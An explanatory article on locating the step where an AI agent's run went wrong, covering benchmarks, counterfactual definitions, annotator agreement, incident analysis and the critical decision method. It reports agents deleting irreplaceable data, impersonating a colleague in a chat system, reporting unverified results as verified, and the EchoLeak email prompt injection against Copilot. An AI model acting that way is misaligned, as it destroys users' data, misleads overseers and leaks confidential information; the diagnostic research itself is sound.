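# Finding the step where an AI agent's trajectory went wrong

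## Why is it hard to see where an agent's run went wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a company's chat system, and reading the results. The tasks range from questions that need some searching to the repair of a large piece of software. A program called the harness or scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns their output to the model. When an agent fails a long task, its developer usually finds out quickly, because a test fails or an answer does not match the expected one. It is much harder to find which of the agent's many actions caused the failure.

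A step is one turn of the agent, usually a piece of reasoning and an action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also includes the result, defining a step as a thought, an action and an observation, which is whatever the environment sends back. A trajectory is the ordered sequence of everything the agent read, wrote and did in one run. A transcript is the written record of a trajectory, and it may leave out the model's reasoning, the end of a long tool output or the state of the files on disk. Anyone who works from the transcript may therefore have less information than the agent had.

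Agents' runs have become long. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Agents take less time than these figures suggest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. The figures are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large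 as the ordinary variation between people would shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The runs that researchers have studied closely are shorter. Those studied by Rahman and colleagues averaged 28 steps for software repair and 33 for work in a terminal, and the longest had 200. Most of the evidence on where errors begin comes from runs of this size, many of them by models that are now a year or more old. The proportions found in these runs may not hold for a day's worth of work.

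### A billing service with the wrong exchange rates

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has to fix a currency bug in a billing service. Two configuration files are relevant to the bug. One lists the exchange rates, and the other specifies whether they are in dollars per euro or euros per dollar. The agent opens only the first file. Later it deletes an old table containing the only copy of past rates that the service still needs.

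| Step | What the agent does | Success chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.70 |
| 1 | Reads the bug report | 0.70 |
| 2 | Reads one of the two configuration files | 0.66 |
| 3 | Notes the exchange rates the wrong way round | 0.35 |
| 4 | Rewrites the conversion code from its note | 0.35 |
| 5 | Runs the tests and dismisses the one that contradicts its note as unreliable | 0.12 |
| 6–8 | Extends the change to the rest of the service | 0.10 |
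| 9 | Deletes the old rate table without a backup | 0 |
| 10–11 | Tidies the code and writes a summary | 0 |
| 12 | Submits the work, which fails | 0 |

The success chance is the probability that the same agent, continuing from a given point, completes the task. A value of 0.35 after step 3 means that if one let the agent go on from there a hundred times, it would finish the job in about 35 of them, presumably by running into the contradicting test and going back to its note. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the same quantity formally:

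V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, agent, B − t)

Here h_t is the history of the run up to step t, and B is the maximum number of steps the agent may take. V starts at the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task. In a failed run it ends at zero, so the drops minus any recoveries must equal the starting value. In the billing case, V drops by 0.04 at step 2, 0.31 at step 3, 0.23 at step 5, 0.02 at step 6 and 0.10 at step 9, which add up to its starting value of 0.70.

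The number depends on the agent as much as on the mistake. A more careful agent might still be at 0.60 after step 3, because it would take the failing test seriously. A person who opens the transcript sees only twelve steps, most of which look like competent work, and a failure at the end, without the right-hand column.

### Where the failure shows and where it began

The billing run fails visibly at step 12, nine steps after its largest loss. Gaps like this are common. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents in a terminal. A model drafted the labels, and two human annotators reviewed each one. The runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the decisive error (roughly, the mistake that settled the outcome) came at a median of step 7. The point after which the annotators saw no further recovery came around step 12, and the first outward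 sign of trouble came around step 16.

In one case, an agent ran a command at step 2 that should have moved it into a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong directory. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that there was no repository to save the work to.

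*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found much the same gap between fault and symptom in a different kind of work. In 88 failed runs by teams of agents answering research questions, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run, also a median. A language model annotated the runs, and the paper reports no human check of these annotations yet, though 59% of the origins the model named were within one step of labels that human experts had made independently.

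Mistakes carry across that distance mostly through the agent's own working material. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists intermediate tables, partial code edits, stored hypotheses and retrieved documents as examples. Later steps reuse this material as if it were correct, and the output is consistent but wrong. In step 4 of the billing run, for example, the agent wrote sound code from a bad note, so a reader who compares step 4 with step 3 will find nothing wrong.

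Rahman and colleagues measured how often one error follows another. In their software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the difference may come from hard stretches of a task, where any agent would err several times in a row, so it does not cleanly measure how much one error causes the next. Still, someone reading the later part of a run will find many errors that result from something earlier. The final step may contain no error at all, as annotators labelled it correct in 84.1% of the failed runs.

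The step where a run starts to go wrong can look just as harmless. Shen and colleagues estimated the chance of success along 47 failed runs by restarting the agent from intermediate points. In 81% of cases, the chance fell most at a step where the agent only read something, but 75% of all steps were reads, so this does little to identify the step. In one run, on a bug in the plotting library matplotlib, the step was a file search that directed the agent to the wrong class. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none of 32 from after it.

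Wang and colleagues found that 68 of 95 failed runs contained an observation or message that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 of those runs. In 19, they acknowledged it and carried on, as the billing agent does at step 5. For example, one verifier remarked that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. In 41 runs, the evidence reached an agent but no agent mentioned it. These runs are hard to investigate because nothing the agents wrote points to the line containing the evidence.

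All of this draws a reader's attention towards the end of the run. Automated readers have the same bias. In *TrajAudit* (2026), 81% of the diagnostic tool's wrong guesses came after the annotated error step, with an average delay of 14.5 steps.

### Mistakes that heal, and mistakes that add up

Many early mistakes do no harm, so looking earlier in the run does not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, but the rate varied widely by environment. Agents working on software recovered 72% of the time, since failing tests and error messages tend to expose mistakes the agents missed. Agents doing general computer work got less of this feedback and recovered 19% of the time. A mistake that is harmless in one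 environment can therefore make a run fail in another, even though it may read the same in both transcripts.

Human experts, too, can mistake an error that the agents later repaired for the cause of a failure. In 11 of their 88 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the experts had. In most of those 11, the experts had marked a real error that the agents then repaired, but a different error that was never corrected made the run fail.

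Other mistakes matter because of the steps around them. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent somebody else the question, addressed to Alex, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming alone would not have stopped the work, and a message to the wrong person is easy to correct. The run failed because the agent never checked whether its question had reached Alex.

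In 26 of the 95 failed runs, a second, causally independent fault also led to the failure. That count does not distinguish faults that cause a failure only in combination from faults that would each have been enough alone. The billing agent's run is of the first kind, because failing to open the second file would have done little harm by itself, but that file would have exposed the reversed note. In the second kind, the run still fails if only one fault is corrected. Other runs may have no single step where they went wrong. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, and Shen and colleagues classed 30 of their 47 as gradual losses.

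Finding the faulty step by hand is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts label 184 failed runs. The experts spent between 23 and 31 hours each and marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain. When an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the same sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Yet most of these runs were short, since more than two thirds came from a system whose failed runs have a median length of ten steps.

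### Ways of looking, and who is asking

The most common approach is to read the transcript, or have another model read it, and mark the step that looks wrong. An investigator can also question the agent about its run, borrowing from the critical decision method, a structured interview that takes a human expert through one past incident several times. Process supervision and credit assignment, two families of methods from model training, score each step separately. An investigator can also replay the run by restoring its state at a chosen step and letting the agent continue, with or without a change, to see how it ends.

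The most useful answer depends on who needs it. A developer who repairs agents wants to find a step where a change would prevent similar failures. In the billing case, that might be step 3, if the fix is to make the agent check units before writing them down, or step 5, if the fix is to forbid agents from dismissing a failing test.

An evaluator comparing agents also needs to know whether the agent caused the failure. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents, and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labelers still blamed an agent for all 25 failures, and in 21 cases they blamed a different agent from the one the filter had stopped.

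Incident investigators start from the damage, so in the billing run they look for step 9, the deletion, even though the chance of success had already fallen to 0.10 before it. They may also need to examine runs that nobody else would call failures. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build worked, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

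## What makes one step the decisive error?

Failure attribution is the task of naming the step responsible for a failed run. Much of the research on it uses a definition that Zhang and colleagues wrote for Who&When, their benchmark of 184 labelled failures. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Which step qualifies depends heavily on how one imagines the corrected run, since that run never took place.

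### The formal definition

The definition starts from the outcome Z of a trajectory τ:

Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails, and 0 if it succeeds

Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. (Who&When covers teams in which one agent acts at a time. With a single agent, only t matters.) An intervention replaces the mistaken action with a correct one. The steps before t stay as they were, and the actions after t are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This produces a new trajectory, τ^(i,t). An indicator records whether the correction rescued the run:

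Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and 0 otherwise

Several mistakes in one run can have an indicator of 1. Zhang and colleagues take the earliest:

t* = min { t : Δ(i,t) = 1 }

The experts who labelled Who&When read the logs and judged what corrections would have changed, but did not carry any out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that several later methods also define the cause by a correction and then judge its effect from the transcript.

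The experts' written instructions also differed from the formula. The experts had to choose an agent first, taking the one with the most serious mistake if several had erred, and then choose one of that agent's steps. Suppose a searching agent makes a small but consequential mistake at step 4, and a coding agent makes a much more serious one at step 20. The formula gives step 4, while the instructions give step 20. The experts also had to name an agent when none had made an obvious mistake, a case in which the formula gives no step.

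### Other criteria, applied to the billing run

The simplest alternative is to take the first mistake of any kind. In the billing run this is step 2, where the agent opens only one of the two configuration files. But most mistakes do not matter. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 7.62 per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, the agents later repaired 61.9% of the errors. Another 6.6% stayed in the record without affecting anything, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number.

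*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first unrecoverable failure. Its annotators marked all the failures in a run and then worked backward from the end. In the billing run, the first unrecoverable failure is the deletion at step 9, because it destroyed the only copy of the old rates and no agent could finish the job without them.

A third criterion is to choose the step where the chance of success falls the most. In the billing run this is step 3, where the agent writes down the exchange rates the wrong way round and the chance falls by 0.31. It is also possible to accept more than one step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) accepts every step that at least one of three experts marked and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. *SearchAuditor* (2026) compromises by labelling one critical step per run and also counting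 a span of neighbouring steps as correct.

| Criterion | Answer in the billing run |
|---|---|
| First mistake of any kind | Step 2, opening one file of two |
| Largest fall in success chance | Step 3, the reversed note |
| First unrecoverable error | Step 9, the deletion |
| Set of acceptable steps | Steps 2, 3, 5 and 9, in some order |

The choice of criterion changes real labels too. Barke and colleagues relabelled 44 runs from Who&When, and only 16 of them kept the same step. Different people did the labelling, so the criterion may not account for all the difference. In one of these runs, a team of agents had to compare documents online. Who&When places the failure at step 3, where the browsing agent could not access the documents. Barke and colleagues place it at step 33, because the team had meanwhile switched to an agent that handles files. That agent downloaded a paper to one location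 and then tried to open it at another, where no file existed.

"Unrecoverable" can mean that the team *did not* recover from an error or, more strongly, that it *could not* have recovered. Step 33 fits the second meaning less clearly, because an agent can usually correct a wrong file path. The annotators' procedure matches the weaker meaning, as they looked for the earliest failure "from which the agent does not recover". In the billing run, the weaker meaning makes step 3 or even step 2 the decisive error, since the agent never corrects its note and never opens the second file. Only the stronger meaning makes it step 9.

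### What happens after the correction

Zhang and colleagues' phrase about later actions causes a problem. If every action after the correction is correct, then correcting the first mistake leaves a run with no mistakes, which always succeeds if the task was possible. The earliest decisive error is then always the first mistake, however harmless. If the billing agent had mistyped a file name at step 1 and fixed it a moment later, the typo would be the decisive error.

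If all the work after a correction is flawless, correcting a mistake leads to success exactly when the task was still possible just before that mistake. The mistakes with an indicator of 1 therefore run from the first mistake through the first one that is unrecoverable in the strong sense. Zhang and colleagues' rule picks the first mistake in this range, and the strong version of Barke and colleagues' criterion picks the last.

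In practice, annotators apply the definition less literally. Qi and colleagues define the decisive error in almost the same words for TrajErrBench, their benchmark of 486 failed runs, and also assume that the rest of the run goes correctly after the fix. In one of the runs, an airline's agent helps a passenger who wants to change a booking and perhaps upgrade to business class for at most $200. At step 9 the agent ignores the passenger's preferred flight times, and at step 13 it leaves a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight, for $152, although the airline requires all flights in a booking to be in the same cabin. The system then tries to charge for business class on both flights, the payment fails several times, and the agent transfers the passenger to a human.

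The annotators chose step 25 as the decisive error, but under the literal definition it would be step 9 or an even earlier mistake. They differ because the annotators' guidelines exclude mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome. This condition is sensible, but the formula doesn't include it.

Other papers restate the definition in ways that change its meaning. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the run continues from the corrected action, but the later actions aren't assumed to be correct. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), which uses the Who&When labels, describes them as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure. Correcting an action that contributed may not be enough to save the run. *DeFA* (2026), a method in which a language model picks the step, also takes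 into account whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. If several steps qualify, the model compares how directly each one explains the failure instead of automatically picking the earliest.

The most natural reading for a developer is that the same agent continues after the correction, so the result is a probability. The table below extends the billing example with invented figures consistent with the earlier ones.

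| Step | Chance if the agent redoes the step unaided | Chance after the mistake | Chance after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, opens one file of two | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 3, reverses the rates | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 5, dismisses the test | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 9, deletes the table | 0.10 | 0 | 0.15 |

Calling a step decisive now requires a threshold. If a correction has to raise the chance of success to at least 0.5, the earliest decisive error is step 2. With a threshold of 0.8 it is step 3, and with 0.9 the run has no decisive error. A threshold of 0.5 is too easy to reach, because the agent would succeed with probability 0.7 if it started again from step 2 without help. One success after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction made the difference.

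The largest-fall criterion can also miss an agent's habits, because the chance of success before a step already reflects what the agent tends to do there. With the table's figures, the agent would dismiss the failing test in about 60% of runs, so its chance is already low before step 5. Correcting step 5 raises the chance by 0.58 over what the agent did, while correcting step 3 raises it by 0.45, even though the fall at step 3 is larger. If the agent always dismissed failing tests, the chance would not fall at step 5 at all, yet this may be the habit most worth fixing.

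### Cases without a clear answer

Some runs contain two mistakes that are each enough to cause the failure, such as the reversed rates and the deleted table in the billing run. If only the rates are corrected and every other action in the log stays the same, the run still fails because the table is gone. If only the deletion is prevented, the service still converts the money wrongly. So when the other actions are held fixed, a run with two sufficient causes has no decisive error. Philosophers and lawyers call this problem overdetermination. If the steps after the correction are assumed to be flawless instead, both mistakes are decisive and the earlier one gets the label. If the agent itself continues after the correction, the answer depends on how likely it is to delete the table again. Some of the second, independent faults that Wang and colleagues found were probably also enough to cause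 the failure on their own.

Mistakes that cause a failure only in combination have the opposite problem, because correcting any one of them prevents the failure. If we ignore the deletion and assume that the second configuration file would certainly have exposed the reversed note, steps 2 and 3 are both decisive. The earliest-step rule breaks the tie by selecting step 2, but this does not show that step 2 matters more. In the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and then waited for Alex to reply, the same rule selects the renaming, though a developer might do better to make the agent check where its messages go.

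Omissions are even harder to assign to a step, because the log has no entry for something the agent never did. The billing agent never checked the direction of the rates. It could have done so at step 2, when it was looking at the configuration, or at step 3, when it wrote the note. Step 4 was its last chance before it relied on the note, and a check at step 8 would still have saved the work. The omission could be assigned to any of these four steps.

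Benchmarks handle omissions by attaching them to something the agent did. Qi and colleagues' annotators could mark only a step with an explicit mistake, backed by evidence in the run, but they still recorded many omissions. Unchecked assumptions account for 14.5% of the critical errors in their customer-service runs, and failure to verify the work accounts for 9.3% in their coding runs. When a tool call returns bad evidence, *SearchAuditor* marks the call as the critical step if the agent should not have made it. Otherwise, it marks the first later step where the agent misreads or misuses the evidence. Such rules make labels more consistent, but they are conventions, and someone else could reasonably choose the last moment when the missing check would have helped.

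In a slow drift, no single step does much damage. Barke and colleagues give an example with 22 marked failures. Between steps 5 and 60, a browsing agent fails ten times to find arrival times for a particular date. From step 66 to step 120, the agent in charge repeatedly tries to get the information by email or phone. The annotators named step 5 as the root cause. But the browsing agent had many more attempts after step 5, so step 5 was not unrecoverable in the strong sense, and it differs from the next nine failures only in that it came first.

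A run can also fail after the agent has repaired its mistake, because of the effort wasted. Qi and colleagues' diagnostic tool keeps a repaired mistake on its list of candidates if the repair used up more than half of the run. The cut-off is arbitrary, but without a rule like it, a run that fails because it ran out of steps might have no candidates. Shen and colleagues classed most of their failed runs as gradual losses, so a benchmark that requires exactly one step per run probably assigns a single step to many runs that failed gradually.

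### How far experts agree

If the decisive error is a real feature of a run, people who look for it independently should find the same step. Who&When offers little evidence on whether they do, because only one of its three experts initially labeled each log. The experts then discussed the many labels they were unsure of until they all agreed, and each checked another's annotations for consistency. The final labels therefore don't show how often independent readers would have agreed.

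Later benchmarks measured this with statistics that correct for luck. The best known for three or more annotators is Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of annotators, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Suppose two people each judge 100 steps and each call 10 of them wrong. By chance they would agree on about 82 steps, mostly because both call most steps correct. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When annotators instead choose one step out of thirty or more, chance agreement is rare, so kappa is close to P_o.

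For TrajErrBench, Qi and colleagues report agreement between annotators as a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding runs, which average 120. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same step 91.2% of the time on customer-service runs and 66.7% of the time on coding runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures by teams of agents, used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. Before any discussion, its annotators reached an alpha of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step.

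However, 0.67 is too high as an estimate of agreement on coding runs in general. The annotators labelled 110 of these runs, but Qi and colleagues calculated agreement on only 86, after dropping the 24 in which no two of the three chose the same step. With those 24 included, pairs of annotators agree about 52% of the time. The published figures also imply that all three agreed in roughly 43 of the 110 runs.

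The annotators also saw the true task specification, details of what had failed (such as the failing tests), and the steps that three language models had proposed. The final labels matched a given model's proposal between 31% and 77% of the time, so no single model determined the result. But all three annotators saw the same short list, which could have raised their agreement even if none of the proposals was right.

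In and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 logs from teams of agents. They hired three specialists, with five to more than ten years of experience, to judge every step of every log. For each step they thought had helped cause the failure, the specialists wrote the reason and what the agent should have done instead. They received no guidance on what counted as a correct strategy. Of the steps anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

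In and colleagues argue that there is often no single right answer, because people disagree about how the agent should have gone about the task. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step where they began writing code. Another accepts starting with code and blames a later step. Both judgements are consistent with the log. In and colleagues also argue that models score badly on older benchmarks partly because those benchmarks accept only one answer.

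The 56.1% overstates the disagreement, though, because the specialists could mark as many steps as they liked, and some people are more thorough than others. If all three mark step 3 of the billing run, one of them adds steps 2 and 9, and another adds step 5, then three of the four marked steps (75%) have a single vote, even though everyone agrees on step 3. It would be more informative to know how often the specialists agreed on the most important step in a log, but MP-Bench did not ask them to choose one.

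The customer-service runs in TrajErrBench show that clear guidelines can get annotators to agree, at least where the task has clear rules. The airline's policy forbids the offer at step 25, so annotators can point to the sentence that the agent violated. Coding tasks seldom come with a rule against choosing the wrong design, and all three annotators agreed in well under half of the coding runs, even with the same guidelines and hints. Annotators probably also struggle with the judgement that the guidelines depend on. In Qi and colleagues' study of 50 runs, kappa was 0.54 on whether a step was an error and only 0.38 on what became of the error, including whether the agent had repaired it.

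Agreement also does not prove that the chosen step caused the failure. Who&When and AgentRx both used careful procedures, but their labels match in only 16 of the 44 runs they share. A guideline can specify which question people should answer, and they often agree once it does. In and colleagues are right that a run has no single decisive step until someone has chosen the question, but they have not shown that people would still disagree as much afterwards. The best current evidence is that people still disagree a good deal about long coding runs even then, so a benchmark for such runs should allow several answers or none.

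### Causes that are not steps

All of these criteria assume that the cause is something the agent did at some point, but it may instead be a missing tool, a vague instruction or a permission that the agent should never have had. Such causes seem common. Barke and colleagues attributed the critical failure in about a third of their 115 runs to missing information in the request, the lack of a suitable tool, an access restriction or safety policy, or a system outage. In one run, the agent in charge asked the browsing agent six times for a snapshot from a YouTube video, which the browsing agent had no means of taking. The label is step 5, the first request, but a correct action at that step would not have supplied the missing tool.

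Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, build this objection into a framework for investigating harm by agents. They borrow from aviation and other fields in which investigators trace an accident back from the operator's error to the conditions behind it. They distinguish three kinds of cause:

- System factors come from the agent's development, such as its training data, its standing instructions from the developer, and the scaffold that connects it to its tools.
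- Contextual factors come from the particular use. They include unclear requests, faulty tools, excessive permissions and malicious text on a web page.
- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, decide well or carry out an action. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

A decisive step is usually a cognitive error. In Ezell and colleagues' framework, such errors are closest to the incident but arise from system and contextual factors. One of their cases is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Marking the step where Copilot followed the instructions would not explain why an outsider's email could reach the model as if it were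 a command, or why nothing stopped the data from leaving. Ezell and colleagues could not answer these questions from public information, and they list the logs and design documents an investigator would need.

Sometimes the test is at fault. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reviews failures on a set of data-engineering tasks and attributes some of them to the benchmark, for instance because the grader rejected an acceptable answer. On a sample of 50 items, reviewers agreed on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault with a kappa of 0.85. It makes sense to answer this coarser question before asking which step went wrong.

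Steps are still useful despite this objection, because they show where a permission or an instruction had its effect. The same "what if" test also works on permissions and instructions, not just actions. In the billing case, an agent without permission to delete tables could not have destroyed the old rates, in this run or any other, but it would still have submitted code with the exchange rates the wrong way round. Ezell and colleagues' framework is also still a proposal, since they did not test whether different investigators using it would find the same causes.

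## How do structured interviews find the decisions that mattered in an expert's work?

Psychologists faced a similar problem with skilled people long before anyone had to diagnose AI agents. The record of a fire may show which orders the commander gave and when, but not what the commander noticed, expected to happen next or could have done instead. The critical decision method is an interview that tries to recover this information. The interviewer takes an expert through one past incident several times, marks the points where the expert could have acted differently, and asks prepared questions about each one.

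### From critical incidents to critical decisions

The method descends from the critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in a 1954 article. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* traces the technique to the Second World War, when Flanagan was trying to improve flight training, bombing missions and combat leadership for the US Army Air Forces. He asked large numbers of trainees and veterans for exact accounts of what had and had not worked in a particular activity. He later turned this into a formal method for identifying what a job requires.

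Such a collection of accounts shows which actions tend to matter in a job, but less about how one person decided what to do in one event. In 1985 the US Army Research Institute funded a study of how people make decisions under extreme time pressure. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco chose to study fire commanders and based their interviews loosely on Flanagan's technique (*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, 1988). They also rode along on a few fire calls, but these were rare and yielded too little data to justify keeping observers on call.

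*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the method in general terms. Klein and MacGregor ask about incidents that were out of the ordinary but that the expert could handle because of long experience. Experts find routine work hard to explain because they do it almost automatically. A completely new problem shows how well someone reasons, but it reveals little about their expertise because they have no experience of such problems.

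### How the interview proceeds

One of the fire chiefs told the interviewers about a burning tanker truck, and his account shows what each stage of the interview contributes.

The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident that required experience, for example because lives were at risk, the standard procedure did not fit or somebody made a mistake. The incident should also be recent, usually from the previous three months, although Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered dramatic incidents well even after a year or more. The chief's incident was 18 months old. A tanker full of jet fuel had overturned on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour, and he had never fought a tanker fire before.

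The expert then tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts as little as possible. This lets the expert decide what to emphasise and keeps the interviewer listening rather than interrogating. The chief recalled seeing black smoke some distance from the address the dispatcher had given, and driving towards it. He found the tanker on its side, burning, with a second tanker about fifty feet behind it. He called for foam, a rescue unit and police to stop the traffic, and he kept his crews back until they had set up streams of water to protect themselves. The foam was bringing the fire under control when a storm sewer behind him exploded. Burning fuel had run into the sewers, so he called for more help and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers.

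On the next pass, the interviewer builds a timeline of the events, with their approximate durations and the information the expert had at each point. The tanker timeline, for example, shows that water from the nearest hydrant was not available until about 15 minutes after the first crews arrived. Building the timeline exposes gaps and contradictions in the story. It also helps the expert remember, since earlier research on eyewitnesses had found that people recall more when they go over events from a different angle. Experts often draw a map as well.

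The interviewer then marks the decision points. Klein and MacGregor define a decision point as a moment when the expert could have acted differently, whether or not the expert thought of an alternative at the time. In the tanker fire, an interviewer might mark the chief's decisions to follow the smoke instead of the reported address, to hold the crews back and to hand over the sewers.

Finally, the interviewer asks about each decision point with a set of probe questions. Klein and MacGregor list eight main types.

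| Probe | What it asks about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Other possible courses of action | A commander could rescue a woman with a harness, a strap or a ladder belt |
| Cues | What the expert saw, heard or felt | The colour of the smoke indicated how hot the fire was |
| Causal factors | What would affect how events developed | The construction of a roof determined whether crews could stand on it |
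| Goal shifts | Changes in what the expert was trying to do | A commander gave up on putting out a fire and evacuated the building |
| Analogues | Earlier incidents that came to mind | A commander remembered a billboard that had fallen when its supports burned, and moved the crowd back |
| Errors | Poor judgements or choices | A trainee tank officer chose a bad lookout position because he misjudged what others could see |
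| Hypotheticals | What might have happened instead | Forest firefighters described what they had expected if they did not act |
| Desired data | Information that would have helped | Military officers wanted more precise positions for enemy and friendly forces |

The examples for errors and desired data come from studies for the Army, and the others come from firefighting. The interviewers also asked how a less experienced officer might have acted, which helps because experts often overlook their own skill. A novice would probably have seen only a burning truck, but the tanker chief was relieved to see that it had ruptured along its length, because he knew an explosion was less likely than if it had split in half.

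The hypothetical probe resembles the "what if" test in Zhang and colleagues' definition of the decisive error, but the interviewer uses it to learn what the expert was expecting and why they acted, not to establish whether a different action would have changed the outcome.

The interviews with fire commanders lasted about two hours each and worked best with two interviewers, and coding one incident afterwards took another three to seven hours. Researchers adapt the method to each setting. Klein and MacGregor note, for instance, that a study of management information specialists left out questions about sights and sounds, which mattered a great deal for paramedics.

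### Decisions without a comparison

Textbook decision theory tells people to list every possible action, estimate the probability and the value of each outcome, and choose the action with the highest expected value:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if one takes action a, v(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. Klein and colleagues doubted that a commander at a fire had time for this calculation. They expected commanders to compare only two options, which they thought was a radical hypothesis, but most commanders said they had considered only one.

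The researchers interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 incidents, and analysed 156 decision points. The officers made 122 of the decisions (78%) in less than a minute. At 127 points (81%), the officer recognised the situation as typical and acted on that basis. Officers consciously compared options at 18 points and had to invent a new course of action at 11. A disproportionate share of these exceptions came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which burned for a week and was unlike anything the local crews had seen. Officers there compared options at 8 of 22 decision points and often decided in groups.

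Klein and colleagues called this way of deciding "recognition-primed". When an expert recognises a situation, they know at once which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people usually do. In the simplest case, they do the usual thing straight away. If there is time, they first imagine carrying it out. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the plan or replace it, but they do not compare plans side by side.

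In one incident, a woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, from the metal supports of a sign. The commander considered several ways to secure her, but only one at a time. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and decided it would endanger both her and his crew. A strap, another standard device, had the same drawback. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He imagined using one, decided it would work and gave the order, all within a minute of arriving.

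The woman was slender, and the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her. Because the rope had not occurred to him at the time, a full account of the options he considered leaves out the one he later thought was best.

Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the fire wasn't behaving as he expected, because a fire that hot should have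 been louder and reacted more to the water.

Leaving the house was probably the most important decision of the incident, yet the officer didn't mention weighing any alternatives when he gave the order or when he explained it. Anyone who looked only for moments when a commander hesitated or compared plans would have missed most of the decision points in the study.

The 81% partly depends on how the researchers counted decision points. A moment qualified if at least two options existed. Officers often could not name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried and sometimes suggested options themselves. An interviewer more willing to accept alternatives would count more decision points, and the share made without a comparison would rise. Other choices probably lowered that share. The researchers selected difficult incidents, where officers would be expected to deliberate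 more than usual, and looked for signs that the officers had compared options before considering other explanations. The exact percentage therefore means little, but the officers' repeated insistence that they had not been choosing is harder to dismiss.

### When experts have more time

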